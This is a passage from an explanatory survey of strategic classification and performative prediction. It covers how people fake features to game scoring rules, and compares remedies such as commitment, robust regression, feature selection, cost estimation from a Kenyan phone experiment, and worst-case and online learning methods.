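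| Weight | Information loss | Misallocation loss | Total loss | Average spent on faking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the feature) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.590 (best commitment) | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 | 0.174 |
| 0.682 (refitting settles) | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 | 0.233 |
| 1 (naive) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Misallocation loss is at its minimum of zero when the weight is 0.682, so a slightly lower weight hardly increases it. But even a slight cut reduces faking, which makes the reports more informative. A small cut from the settled weight therefore always helps. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight overall is also below any positive weight at which refitting could settle.

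To get this benefit, the planner has to keep its weight fixed after seeing the new data. If it commits to 0.590 and then runs the regression, the regression gives a weight of 0.742. Switching to that weight would reduce the loss to 0.258 until participants noticed, and then raise it to 0.370.

In this example, commitment reduces the loss by only 9% compared with patient refitting. Most of the improvement over the naive rule comes from responding to the faking, which refitting also does. Frankel and Kartik show that when gaming ability is unrelated to the natural feature, the best weight is always at least 79% of the settled weight. The gain from commitment can be much larger if people with low natural features are better at faking. In an extreme case, the settled rule is barely better than ignoring the data, while the best rule makes almost no mistakes.

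Committing also requires market power. A bank that deliberately underuses credit records will lose money to competitors that use them fully, so Frankel and Kartik expect competitive markets to end up at the settled weight. They suggest that admissions may become less accurate as colleges compete more, because no single college can reduce the pressure to prepare for the test.

#### Exceptions

The best weight can even exceed 1 if people with low natural features fake more than others. Their faking narrows the gaps between reports, so a planner may need a higher weight to restore the real differences. Frankel and Kartik suggest this pattern is plausible for online sellers, since those who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on quality.

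A planner may also value gaming ability itself. A college might want students who prepare well for tests, because the skill will help them in later courses. A higher weight makes reports more informative about gaming ability and less informative about x. In the example, the best weight is above the settled one if gaming ability accounts for more than about 38% of what the planner wants to match.

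All these results are for linear rules, in which each extra point reported is worth the same. More complicated rules might do better, but they are harder to analyse and to explain to the public.

### Stable rules and optimal rules

Refitting is routine in machine learning, where engineers often treat a change in the data as something that happens to them from outside. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, instead let the data depend on the rule. If the planner uses a rule θ, the data come from a distribution D(θ), and the *performative risk* of the rule is its average loss on those data:

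PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

A rule is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it is a fixed point, meaning that it is the best rule for the data it produces. In the example, 0.590 is optimal and 0.682 is stable.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges quickly to a stable rule if the loss is smooth and curves upwards by at least a certain amount everywhere, and if a small change in the rule changes the data only slightly. Without these conditions, refitting may never settle. Under similar conditions, stable rules are also close to optimal ones. The results cover faking under many cost functions, because they depend only on how strongly the data react to the rule.

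The theory also covers self-fulfilling predictions, for which the optimal rule can respond more strongly than the stable one. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1, the planner forecasts a probability of ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where ε measures the influence of the forecast. Refitting settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε), but the optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2 and X is 1, the stable forecast is 75%, and the event happens 75% of the time. The optimal forecast is 83%, although the event then happens only 77% of the time. The exaggerated forecast does better overall because it pushes the true probability further from 50%, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

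A lender that followed this logic would exaggerate the risk of doubtful borrowers and charge them more, which would cause more of them to default. Its forecasts would have a smaller squared error, but few people would consider the outcome better.

A stable rule can also be a poor compromise. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which the only stable rule has the highest performative risk, by an arbitrarily large margin. This can happen even when the data react weakly enough for refitting to converge, so a planner who keeps refitting could end up with the worst available rule.

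### When refitting never settles

In this example, refitting fails to settle whenever the standard deviation of gaming ability is above 2. Suppose the participants who can fake have a gaming ability of 6 instead of 2, so the standard deviation is 3. Each refit then changes the weight from β to 1/(1 + 9β²), and the weight ends up alternating between 0.87 and 0.13. The planner's loss alternates between about 5.2 and 0.76, whereas committing to a weight of one-third would give a loss of 0.56 every time.

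*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) simulates a more dramatic case with three features and 10,000 people. The first feature is by far the best predictor and the easiest to fake. The cost of faking is quadratic for everyone, but ten times as high for a random half of the population. The planner knows this distribution but not which half each person is in.

| Rule | Weights on the three features | Squared loss on the data used to fit it | Squared loss in use |
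|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 3.01, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| First refit | −0.02, 2.84, −2.34 | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Second refit | 3.01, 0.09, 0.10 | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| 1,000th refit | 3.54, −0.52, 0.70 | 0.32 | 8,401 |
| 1,001st refit | 0.30, 2.60, −2.16 | 1.57 | 1,101 |
| Robust rule | 0.29, 0.50, −0.01 | 7.27 | 6.86 |

Under ordinary regression, people who can easily fake their features raise their payments by about 90, while the others raise theirs by about 9. This makes the first feature useless for prediction, so the first refit combines the other two as a substitute. Participants then raise the second feature and lower the third, which has a negative weight. They now have little reason to fake the first feature, so it predicts well again, and the second refit returns almost exactly to the original rule.

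At every round, the planner's own data suggest that the new rule will work well. The robust rule looks much worse on honest data because it gives up accuracy there to be accurate once people respond to it. Björkegren and colleagues find the robust rule by minimising the average squared error after replacing each person's features with those they would report under the rule.

The comparison with 4,198 exaggerates the benefit of the robust rule, since ignoring all three features and paying everyone the average would give a loss of about 10 (calculated from the simulation's settings). The robust rule's loss is about 30% lower than that. Björkegren and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate a case where faking does great damage, so the simulation doesn't show how much damage is typical. They also tested their approach on real smartphone users in Kenya.

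A planner can dampen the swings by refitting to the data from all previous rounds instead of only the last. In a slightly different simulation in an earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), this method needed more than a thousand announced rules to approach the equilibrium. But the loss in use fell quickly, from 3,961 to 626 after one refit, 8.4 after two and 4.4 after three, compared with 1.9 for the robust rule. The larger problem is the harm to people from very bad decisions in the first two rounds.

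The earlier version also tested a robust rule based on wrong faking costs. The loss was 10.8 when the planner assumed faking was twice as costly as it was and ignored that faking one feature could affect the cost of faking another. This is much better than ordinary regression, but again slightly worse than paying everyone the average.

### Scores that combine several features

With several features, the planner can shift weight from those that are easy to fake to those that are harder to fake. Standard statistical methods for simplifying a formula will not do this by themselves. LASSO, for example, penalizes the total size of the weights, which pushes some of them to zero. Björkegren and colleagues applied it to two features, and the better predictor was also easier to fake. As they increased the penalty, LASSO dropped the harder-to-fake feature first, because it selects features only by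 how well they predict in honest data.

In *Scoring Strategic Agents*, Ball (2019) asks how to weight the features when the organisation that calculates the score does not make the decision. His main example is FICO, the company behind the dominant American credit score. FICO combines a borrower's features into a score, and a bank uses the score to decide what to offer. One feature is the share of available credit in use, which borrowers can lower by spreading their spending over several cards.

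A bank that sees the features has the commitment problem described above, because it will want to use them fully once the data arrive. The scoring company can make the commitment on the bank's behalf by showing it only the score, because the bank then can't tell which features produced it.

The company's choice is still limited because the bank can rescale the score. Suppose a borrower's quality is the sum of two independent features, each with a variance of 1. Borrowers fake the first exactly as in the example with a gaming ability of 0 or 2, and cannot fake the second. If the company used weights of 0.590 and 1, the bank would find that differences in the score understated differences in quality by about 8%. The bank would then respond more strongly to the score, which would encourage more faking.

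To prevent this, the company has to make the score correct on average. It does so by giving too much weight to the second feature.

| Arrangement | Weight on the feature people fake | Weight on the other feature | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank sees both features and commits to nothing | 0.682 | 1 | 0.318 |
| The bank sees only the company's score | 0.616 | 1.085 | 0.299 |
| The bank commits to a decision rule | 0.590 | 1 | 0.289 |

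Ball proves that, in nearly all cases with several features, the bank makes better decisions when it sees only the score than when it sees everything. A bank that could commit to its decisions would do better still. With only one feature, a linear score gives no advantage, because the bank can undo any change in that feature's weight.

Ball also works out which features the company should underweight most. These include features that some people can fake much more easily than others. Less obviously, the company should underweight a feature more when it is more informative about quality. A bank that could see such a feature would respond strongly to it, so borrowers would put a lot of effort into faking it, and there is more to gain from discouraging them.

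The arrangement requires a scoring company that wants the bank's decisions to be accurate and a bank that sees only the score. Ball argues that a company selling scores for a share of the bank's profits would want accuracy. The requirement that the bank see only the score is harder to meet, since lenders often have other information about their applicants. Ball also assumes that gaming ability is unrelated to quality, which would be wrong if, for example, financially careful people were better both at managing their scores and at repaying.

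### When to drop a feature

Dropping a feature is easier to explain than giving it a carefully chosen weight. But a planner who drops some features and keeps the rest at full weight is assuming, as Björkegren and colleagues point out, that people can fake the dropped features freely and the others not at all, while most features are somewhere in between.

In the one-feature example, dropping the feature is never the best choice. A small weight β reduces the first part of the loss by about 2β, while the noise from faking grows only with β⁴. Even if half the participants had a gaming ability of 20, the best weight would be 0.16, giving a loss of 0.77, compared with 1 if the planner dropped the feature.

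So the case for dropping features depends on the planner being unable to set each weight freely. Kaur and colleagues argue that government agencies often can't, because their formulas are embedded in regulations and departures from standard methods are hard to defend. The paper therefore studies a planner that can only choose which features to keep and fit their weights by *ridge regression*, which minimises the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. Raising λ shrinks all the weights towards zero.

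Everyone in Kaur and colleagues' model has the same faking costs, so faking raises every payment by the same amount. As in the example with equal gaming ability, a planner who knew the costs could fully correct for faking by subtracting this amount. They rule this out by assuming that the planner takes the intercept from honest data, as standard methods do. Under this assumption, shrinking the weights reduces overpayment, whereas in Frankel and Kartik's model it reduces noise that no intercept could remove.

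Kaur and colleagues compare the planner's error with the lowest error it could achieve by setting every weight individually, still without correcting the intercept. If it keeps a set of features S and chooses the best λ, its extra error is at most

predictive loss − manipulability gain + heterogeneity gap.

- *Predictive loss* is the accuracy that the planner gives up on honest data by dropping features. It is small if the remaining features contain nearly the same information.
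- *Manipulability gain* is the reduction in the harm from faking. This harm includes both the overpayment and the accuracy the planner loses by moving the weights away from their best values on honest data.
- The *heterogeneity gap* is the cost of having a single λ for all the features in S. It is zero if they are all equally easy to fake, and grows as they become more different.

A planner who sets every weight individually never benefits from losing a feature, because they could always set its weight to zero. For this planner, the manipulability gain from dropping a feature can't exceed the predictive loss, although the formula seems to allow it. Dropping a feature can help only by making the remaining ones easier to control with a single λ.

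#### Keeping a feature that is easy to fake

This explains why Kaur and colleagues reject the common practice of dropping the features people fake most. Suppose two useful features are very easy to fake, to the same degree. If the planner keeps only these two, one value of λ can shrink both by the right amount. In calculations with four features, the best choice was often to keep such a pair and increase λ, even when the other two features were much harder to fake. The planner dropped one or both of the pair only when they differed too much from each other or predicted too little.

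If the law requires a planner to keep a feature, Kaur and colleagues suggest verifying it more strictly, so that faking it becomes about as hard as faking the others. Under their assumptions, making features more equally hard to fake is useful in itself.

#### Replacing it with a proxy

The case for dropping a feature is stronger when the planner has a *proxy*, another feature that is closely correlated with it and harder to fake. In a second set of calculations, the proxy had no predictive value of its own. The planner kept both features when they were only loosely correlated, but did best by dropping the original and keeping the proxy when the correlation was high and the original was easy enough to fake.

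Whether a planner should keep a feature depends on which other features are available and how strongly the planner will shrink the weights, so the planner can't decide by ranking features one at a time.

These models leave out another, more practical reason to use fewer features. Björkegren and colleagues cite research by Niehaus and others on programmes whose officials can be bribed. Adding indicators of poverty can make such programmes worse at reaching the poor, because eligibility becomes harder to verify.

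### A simulation of Medicare payments

Kaur and colleagues tested their method on simulated Medicare data. They generated diagnoses for 5,000 people from a national health survey, whose respondents had no financial reason to exaggerate. The simulated data included 30 of the 115 diagnosis groups in Medicare's formula. They treated the published payment weights as the true effect of each diagnosis on spending. They judged how easy each diagnosis was to fake using estimates of how much more often private insurers record it.

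For each of many values of λ, the method searches for the best set of features by adding, dropping and swapping them one at a time. Keeping 20 of the 30 groups gave the lowest error, but keeping 25 was nearly as good. With 25 groups, the error after insurers responded was about 40% lower than under ridge regression with all 30.

The method also did better than excluding the ten groups of diagnoses that contribute most to upcoding, as health policy researchers had proposed. Six of those ten appeared in the data, and the formula with 25 diagnosis groups kept all six and dropped some less suspect diagnoses instead. Choosing features only by how well they predict, or only by how hard they are to fake, also gave worse results, as did choosing a good set of features without shrinking the weights.

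This is reasonable evidence against excluding diagnoses just because insurers exaggerate them, but the 40% figure is little guide to what Medicare could save. The researchers generated spending from the same kind of linear formula they then fitted, and no insurer took part. The 85 diagnosis groups are missing partly because privacy rules excluded rare combinations of illnesses, and rare illnesses may greatly affect payments.

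The model also assumes that the planner knows the faking costs, that they are quadratic and the same for every insurer, and that insurers respond only once. Under these assumptions, Medicare could eliminate the damage by subtracting a fixed amount per patient. In practice, an insurer that upcodes adds a whole diagnosis to one patient's record and nothing to another's, and some insurers are better at it than others. A fixed deduction would then underpay insurers that report honestly and overpay the most aggressive ones. Smaller weights would also reduce this problem, but the simulation does not measure by how much.

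### Shrinking or subtracting

Correcting the intercept also requires an accurate estimate of faking costs. Kaur and colleagues illustrate the risk of a poor estimate with one feature whose variance and true weight are both 1. Everyone has the same gaming ability, but the planner knows only that it is between 0.5 and 2.5.

If the planner keeps the weight at 1 and subtracts 1.5, the middle of the range, its payments may be wrong by as much as 1 in either direction, for a worst-case loss of 1. If it uses ridge regression with λ = 1 and subtracts nothing, the weight falls to ½, and it loses ¼ by responding too weakly to real differences. At worst it also overpays everyone by 2.5 × ¼ = ⅝, which adds 25/64. The total worst-case loss is 41/64, or about 0.64, so shrinking is safer than subtracting.

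The planner can instead use a weight of β and subtract 1.5β². Its payments can then be wrong by at most β² in either direction, so its worst-case loss is (1 − β)² + β⁴. This is the same formula as in the example with unequal gaming ability, so the best weight is again 0.590, with a loss of 0.289. Uncertainty about how well people in general can fake therefore has the same effect on the best weight as uncertainty about who can fake.

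A proxy can reduce the loss further. In another of the paper's examples, the planner has a second feature with a 0.98 correlation to the first and a known gaming ability of 0.5.

| Rule | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|
| Original feature at full weight, with an intercept correction | 1 |
| Both features, with ridge regression | 0.240 |
| Proxy alone, without shrinking | 0.270 |
| Proxy alone, with ridge regression | 0.172 |

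Here, too, the planner would do better by correcting the intercept. It knows how much people will fake the proxy, so it can use the proxy at nearly full weight and subtract exactly the right amount, which reduces the loss to about 0.04.

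## Estimating what faking costs, and planning without knowing it

Most of the remedies so far require knowing the cost of faking. The cutoff of 0.85 and the slope of the graded lottery both depend on faking costing 4 per unit, and a planner who reweights features has to know the cost of faking each one. Most of the papers discussed above assumed these costs, but Björkegren and colleagues, whose refitting simulation appears in the previous section, measured them in a field experiment in Kenya.

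### The Kenyan experiment

Some phone apps in Kenya set loan amounts based on how applicants use their phones. Björkegren and colleagues cite an estimate that 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time. They also cite a case in which a fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's formula, then took $30,000 in a day. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people based on traits that an app predicted from their phone use.

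The experiment involved 1,557 people. They were adults with smartphones who could travel to a research centre in Nairobi, and they installed an app that recorded over 1,000 features of their phone use. The study ran for 27 weeks in 2019 and early 2020, with three kinds of week:

- In control weeks, participants received a fixed payment whatever they did. This showed their natural behaviour.
- In single-behaviour weeks, the app offered each participant a randomly chosen rate for a randomly chosen behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text sent after 6pm. A few rates were negative. Payments stopped at 1,000 shillings, or about $10.
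- In the final weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they had a certain trait, such as a high income. The researchers randomly chose whether a standard or a robust rule did the guessing, and whether participants could see the formula and try it out on a calculator.

We can estimate the faking cost from single-behaviour weeks. Write the quadratic cost from the previous section as cd²/2, where d is the change in behaviour. Then c is the rate of pay divided by d. If a payment of 1 cent per text leads to 29 extra texts a week, c is about 0.035.

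| Behaviour | Estimated c, in US cents | Predicted weekly increase at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Texts sent or received, 6pm to 10pm | 0.057 | 18 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Calls with people not in the contact list | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Different people who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Texting was by far the easiest behaviour to change. Participants found it easier to make extra calls than to receive them, though they could apparently get help from friends. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, people also sent more texts, perhaps to ask their contacts to ring.

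Some of the other estimates are very large, such as a c of over 3 million for the average length of a call. This figure should not be taken literally, because the estimation method shrinks weak responses towards zero, and a response near zero implies a nearly infinite cost. The estimates are uncertain even for behaviours with low estimated costs. In a simple regression, paying one more cent per text raised the number of texts by about 25 a week, with a standard error of 16. The evidence that people responded to the payments in general is much stronger than the evidence for any single estimate.

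Gaming ability also varied. People who described their technical skills as advanced found faking about 9% easier than others. When all differences between people are counted, including those that no recorded characteristic explained, someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could fake twice as easily as someone at the 10th.

Behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the rate of pay, although people responded less to penalties. This supports the assumption of quadratic costs. But if costs are quadratic, the first bit of faking costs almost nothing, so a falsification-proof rule has to treat everybody alike. A planner therefore needs to know the shape of the cost of faking the features it uses.

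### How the robust rule performed

The standard rules came from LASSO, fitted to data from the control weeks. The robust rules also accounted for the estimated faking costs. Every rule used at most three features so that participants could read it on a small screen.

To predict income, LASSO added 0.63 cents for each call made and 0.07 for each text received, and deducted 0.40 for each text sent. The robust rule cut the deduction for texts sent to 0.11. It dropped texts received and instead deducted 0.12 for each evening text, which is a little harder to fake. The amount added for each call fell only to 0.54.

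Björkegren and colleagues report the following errors across all traits. The error is the square root of the average squared difference between what the rule paid someone and what they should have received based on their true trait.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Participants could not see the formula | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Participants could see the formula | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When participants could see the formula, the robust rule's error was 11% lower, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was 5% and could easily be due to chance, since each disclosed rule had fewer than 100 observations.

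Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%, with a standard error of 5.9 percentage points. Switching to the robust rule and disclosing its formula raised the error by only 9.3% compared with the undisclosed standard rule, with a standard error of 4.2 points. The robust rule performed about 11% worse when disclosed than when undisclosed.

These figures differ between versions of the paper. They were 23% and about 8% in the 2020 version, and 17% and 6% in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023). The final appendix also repeats the comparison using only people whom the app had never paid for the behaviours in the rule. With disclosure, the robust rule again did about 12% better. But the standard rule's error was $4.68 with disclosure and $5.12 without it, so disclosure seemed to do no harm, although the $5.12 figure is imprecise.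 The robust rule's advantage is therefore better established than the exact loss of accuracy from disclosure.

Participants who could see the formula changed their behaviour in the rewarded direction in about 75% of cases, compared with 39% for those who knew only which trait the app was looking for. Someone trying to look rich may well send more texts, not knowing that the formula deducts money for texting.

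Neither kind of rule predicted much. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence scores. One challenge paid people for appearing to have above-median intelligence, with a target of $10 for those above the median and nothing for the rest. Paying everyone $5 would give an error of $5.00, and the researchers expected their best rules to give an error of about $4.97. The experiment is a reasonable test of whether accounting for faking helps, but it gives little reason to allocate money by these phone records.

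#### Small stakes and short rounds

Under the income rule, ten extra calls earned a participant about 5 or 6 cents. The average weekly payment was under $4, similar to a typical phone loan in Kenya but far below the value of a college place or years of health insurance. Larger prizes could lead people to fake more and to use different methods. A cost curve estimated from small weekly payments would not have predicted that the fraudster would use 30 SIM cards rather than just send a few more texts.

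Each rule also lasted only a week, so participants had little time to share tricks or find someone to help them. The rules were linear, so each extra call or text changed the payment by the same amount up to the limit, and a yes-or-no cutoff might produce different behaviour. The researchers chose the traits partly because the standard and robust rules differed for them, which probably makes the robust rule's average benefit look larger than it would for a random trait.

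The cost estimates were good enough to improve the rules, but they led the researchers to overestimate the standard rules' error. With disclosure, they expected that error to be $7.78, and it was $4.64. Their prediction for the robust rules was closer, at $4.02 compared with an actual error of $4.13. They suggest that a planner may not need precise cost estimates if the estimates help it avoid the rules that people can exploit most.

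### Cheaper estimates

A planner could also ask people to predict how others would behave. Björkegren and colleagues tried this with 13 experts and 158 online workers. The costs implied by their predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the costs estimated from the experiment. For the seven behaviours used in the income and intelligence rules, the highest experimental cost was about 100 times the lowest, but the predictions implied a ratio of only 1.5.

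These poor estimates were still useful for income. In a simulation of the disclosed income rule, the error was $3.88 with the standard rule, $3.64 with the rule based on survey answers and $3.59 with the rule based on the experiment. The survey therefore provided about 80% of the improvement that the experiment did, though it provided none for intelligence.

A trial can estimate costs without following people for months. When the researchers used only one randomly chosen paid week per person and averaged the results over many such draws, the cost estimates were almost the same as before. Any single draw was much noisier, so a programme that observes each applicant once would need more applicants. The method can also work where a rule is already in use, if the planner randomly varies the reward for each feature. The planner must then estimate natural behaviour by subtracting an estimate of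 the faking caused by the existing rule, which makes the results more sensitive to the assumed form of the cost.

### When a small error is expensive

Rough estimates are not always good enough. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, consider a planner who must choose one rule without being able to test or revise it. They prove that for any two different sets of feature costs in a broad class, however similar, there is a population for which a perfect rule exists under each set, but any rule that is perfect under one set gets half the decisions wrong under the other.

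Changing the population in the running example shows why. Suppose half the participants have a natural score of 0.61 and deserve a prize, and half have a score of 0.59 and do not. At a faking cost of 4 per unit, the first group can reach 0.86 and the second 0.84, so a cutoff of 0.85 separates them. If the true cost is 4.2, the first group can reach only 0.848 and nobody passes. If it is 3.8, the second group can reach 0.853 and everybody passes. A 5% error in the estimated cost, in either direction, reduces accuracy from 100% to 50%.

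Deliberately assuming a low cost of faking does not help. A planner who assumes a cost of 3.8, to be safe, will set the cutoff at 0.863, which no deserving person can reach if the true cost is 4. The low assumption is meant to keep undeserving people out, but deserving people also have to fake to reach the cutoff, and the planner has overestimated how much they can fake.

In the original running example, where scores are evenly spread, a wrong estimate of the cost of faking does much less harm at the same cutoff of 0.85. If faking costs 5 instead of 4, the surplus falls only from 0.08 to 0.07875, because the planner misjudges only people for whom giving them the prize is worth nearly the same to the planner as keeping it. Knowing the cost matters most when many people have similar scores and the planner cares a lot about telling them apart.

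Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also study a less contrived population, in which the features of the deserving and the undeserving follow two bell curves with different centres. Suppose the best rule is right 99.9% of the time. If the planner misjudges how far people can move their scores by one standard deviation, about 1% more of its decisions are wrong. If it is off by three standard deviations, about 23% more are wrong, and if it is off by six, the rule is no better than a coin toss.

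Errors in estimated costs matter most for the features that are easiest to fake, because the amount of faking depends on the inverse of the cost. In the Kenyan figures, if the true cost for texts were 0.030 instead of 0.035, a payment of 1 cent would produce about five more texts than expected. The same absolute error in the cost for calls would change the prediction by only 0.02 calls. Small errors for many features can also add up to a large error in the total score.

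### Planning for the worst case

A planner who cannot estimate the cost exactly may still be able to give a range for it. Suppose the planner in the running example knows only that faking costs between 2.5 and 5 per unit, so participants can raise their scores by between 0.2 and 0.4. The table gives the surplus for five possible rules.

| Rule | Cost is 2.5 | Cost is 4 | Cost is 5 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
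| Naive cutoff, 0.6 | 0 | 0.0488 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Cutoff for a cost of 4, 0.85 | 0.0688 | 0.08 | 0.0788 | 0.0688 |
| Cutoff for the lowest cost, 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.0688 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Worst-case cutoff, 0.9 | 0.075 | 0.0788 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Graded lottery, 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.0733 | 0.0733 | 0.0733 | 0.0733 |

The best cutoff for the worst case assumes that people can raise their scores by 0.3, the middle of the possible range. A cutoff planned for the lowest cost is too strict and does worse than one based on guessing a cost of 4. Planning for the lowest cost does work for the lottery, because a slope that deters people with a cost of 2.5 also deters everyone with a higher cost. The lottery guarantees almost as much surplus as the best worst-case cutoff, but participants would spend between 0.1 and 0.2 on faking under any of the cutoffs.

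With several features, the calculation is harder. In Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's model, the most that faking can add to a total score, if costs behave like ordinary distances, is

k = u × √(Σⱼ (βⱼ/σⱼ)²),

where u is the value of acceptance, βⱼ is the weight on feature j and σⱼ is the cost per unit of faking that feature alone. With one feature, a weight of 1 and a cost of 4, k is 0.25, as before. The planner specifies a range for each σⱼ and looks for the weights that minimise the highest loss anywhere in those ranges. The algorithm repeats three steps:

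1. For the current weights, find the smallest and largest k that the possible costs allow.
2. Find the k in this range that gives the highest loss. The costs affect the loss only through this one number, and a graph of the loss against k consists of straight segments, so the algorithm has to check only the corners and the ends of the range.
3. Adjust the weights slightly to reduce the loss at that k.

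The loss here stands in for the number of mistakes, which is too irregular to minimise directly. This loss is never lower than the true error rate, so a low worst-case loss guarantees few mistakes. It is max{0, 1 − score − k} for a deserving person and max{0, 1 + score + k} for an undeserving one, where score is the person's score before faking.

The first expression causes a difficulty because faking helps deserving people to pass. Their loss therefore falls as k rises, which can create several separate low points where the algorithm might get stuck. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld solve this by adding a penalty of λk. If λ is at least the share of people who deserve acceptance, the penalty cancels the troublesome term and leaves a single low point. Unlike the penalties in LASSO and ridge regression, it is heaviest on weights for features that are easy to fake.

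After T repetitions, the worst-case loss exceeds the best achievable by an amount of order 1/√T, plus an error that shrinks as the planner collects data on more people. The planner runs all the repetitions on a computer before announcing anything.

The theory does not specify how wide the planner should make the ranges. If they are too narrow, they may miss the true cost, and the guarantee no longer holds. If they are very wide, the planner sacrifices accuracy to protect against costs that nobody will face. People may also fake in a way the planner had not considered. *Linear Models are Robust Optimal Under Strategic Behavior* addresses this case by judging each rule on its worst result over every action people might take, including unknown ones. It concludes that linear rules are best by this standard. Such rules have no cutoff, so an unforeseen trick that changes a score slightly can bring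 only a slightly better outcome.

#### Costs that depend on the rule

The rule itself may also change the future cost of faking, a problem that Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026) model. In the running example, suppose that participants' spending under the cutoff of 0.85 pays for a coaching industry, which reduces the cost of faking from 4 to 3 by the following year. The surplus then falls to 0.0765. The planner can restore it by moving the cutoff to 0.933, but this continues to fund the coaching industry. If coaching lowers the cost to 2.5, the cutoff reaches the top of the scale and cannot go higher.

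Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's guarantee still holds when costs change within the planner's range. That range should therefore include costs that the planner's own rule might cause. A rule under which nobody fakes has an extra advantage, since participants have no reason to pay coaches to help them fake.

### Learning over repeated rounds

A planner who can change its rule often may not need to know the costs in advance. Dong and colleagues study a planner who meets one person per round. The planner announces a set of weights, sees the report the person gives in response, and later learns whether the person was deserving. It never sees the person's true features or their faking cost, which can vary from person to person.

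The planner wants to do nearly as well as it would have done with the best single rule. The difference is its *Stackelberg regret*:

Σₜ loss(βₜ, report under βₜ) − min over β of Σₜ loss(β, report under β).

The second term accounts for how people would have responded to a different rule, which ordinary regret ignores. Under the naive cutoff in the running example, everyone who faked reported exactly 0.6. A planner who applied other cutoffs to the same reports would wrongly conclude that a cutoff of 0.61 excludes them all, when they would have reported 0.61 instead.

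If the planner knew how its loss changed with each weight, it could improve the weights step by step. It doesn't know this when people fake, because it sees their response to only one rule. Dong and colleagues therefore build on an older method that changes the weights slightly in a random direction each round. The method then moves the weights away from that direction, far if the loss is high and hardly at all if it is low. Each step is very noisy, but on average the steps reduce the loss. When the planner learns that someone was deserving, it can calculate the right direction exactly, because the model assumes that deserving people never fake.

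That assumption fits spam filters, since ordinary people do not disguise their emails, but it fits admissions poorly, because good applicants pay for coaching too. It keeps the problem manageable, because faking by deserving people produced the separate low points in Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's model. The method also requires faking costs that curve upwards, such as the square of the distance, so it does not cover the running example, where the cost per unit is constant.

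With d features and T rounds, the total regret is at most of order √d × T^(3/4) if everybody fakes, and closer to √T if few people do. In the first case, the average regret per round shrinks like √d/T^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds, and reducing it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many. A website that can try a new rule on every visitor may have enough rounds to do that.

Later work has mostly changed the assumptions. According to Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's summary, Harris and colleagues (2023) bound a stronger form of regret when only deserving people respond, and Shao and colleagues (2023) let the limit on how far people can change their features vary from person to person. Lechner and colleagues (2023) use repeated announcements to learn which feature changes are possible, without assuming that people respond optimally. Lin and Zrnic (2023) experiment first and then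 choose a rule, and they allow the planner's model of behaviour to be wrong.

None of these guarantees protects the people who face the planner in the early rounds. Regret adds up losses over all rounds, so a planner can have low average regret even if its first few decisions were terrible.

### Participants who think ahead

Dong and colleagues assume that each person cares only about the current round, but a participant who will come back has a reason to mislead the planner. Take the example from the previous section in which a planner pays each participant the amount of their reported feature, and suppose that the only participant is a large insurer with a gaming ability of 1. In the first year, its best response is to exaggerate by 1, which costs 0.5 and leaves a net gain of 0.5. The planner notices and deducts 1 from the next payment. Even if the insurer exaggerates by 1 again in the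 second year, it ends up 0.5 worse off that year than if it hadn't faked and the planner had deducted nothing.

If the insurer instead reports honestly in the first year, it gives up 0.5. The planner concludes that the insurer cannot fake and deducts nothing, so the insurer gains 0.5 by exaggerating in the second year. Giving up 0.5 in the first year therefore leaves it better off by 1 in the second, which is worthwhile unless it values next year's money at less than half of this year's.

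This tactic matters much less when there are many participants. If n identical insurers each value next year's money as much as this year's, and the planner deducts the average exaggeration, each insurer reduces its faking by only a fraction 1/n, or 1% with 100 insurers. Misleading the planner is therefore mainly a concern with a few large organisations, or with small ones that coordinate. Families applying to schools have little influence on what the planner learns.

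Haghtalab, Lykouris, Nietert and Wei (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, propose that the planner wait before acting on what it sees. The reward for misleading it then arrives later, so participants who discount the future respond almost as if only the present mattered. The planner needs a learning method that tolerates small departures from the best response. It also learns more slowly, and the delay gives little protection against an organisation as patient as the planner.

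### A programme that rarely changes its rule

A welfare agency that revises its eligibility formula every four years would announce only ten rules in 40 years. The factor T^(1/4) would by then have reached only 1.8, which is too small for the regret bound to be useful, and each bad rule would have lasted four years. Online learning is therefore unsuitable for such a programme, although the slow revisions do mean that most applicants gain nothing by misleading the agency.

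The agency would do better to run a trial before the launch and then plan for the worst case across the costs that remain plausible. The trial can be small, but its rewards should be as close as possible to the value of the benefit, since the Kenyan payments are weak evidence of what people would do for a much larger sum. If the agency can allocate at random, a graded lottery designed for the lowest plausible cost is a strong alternative, unless the first bit of faking costs almost nothing.

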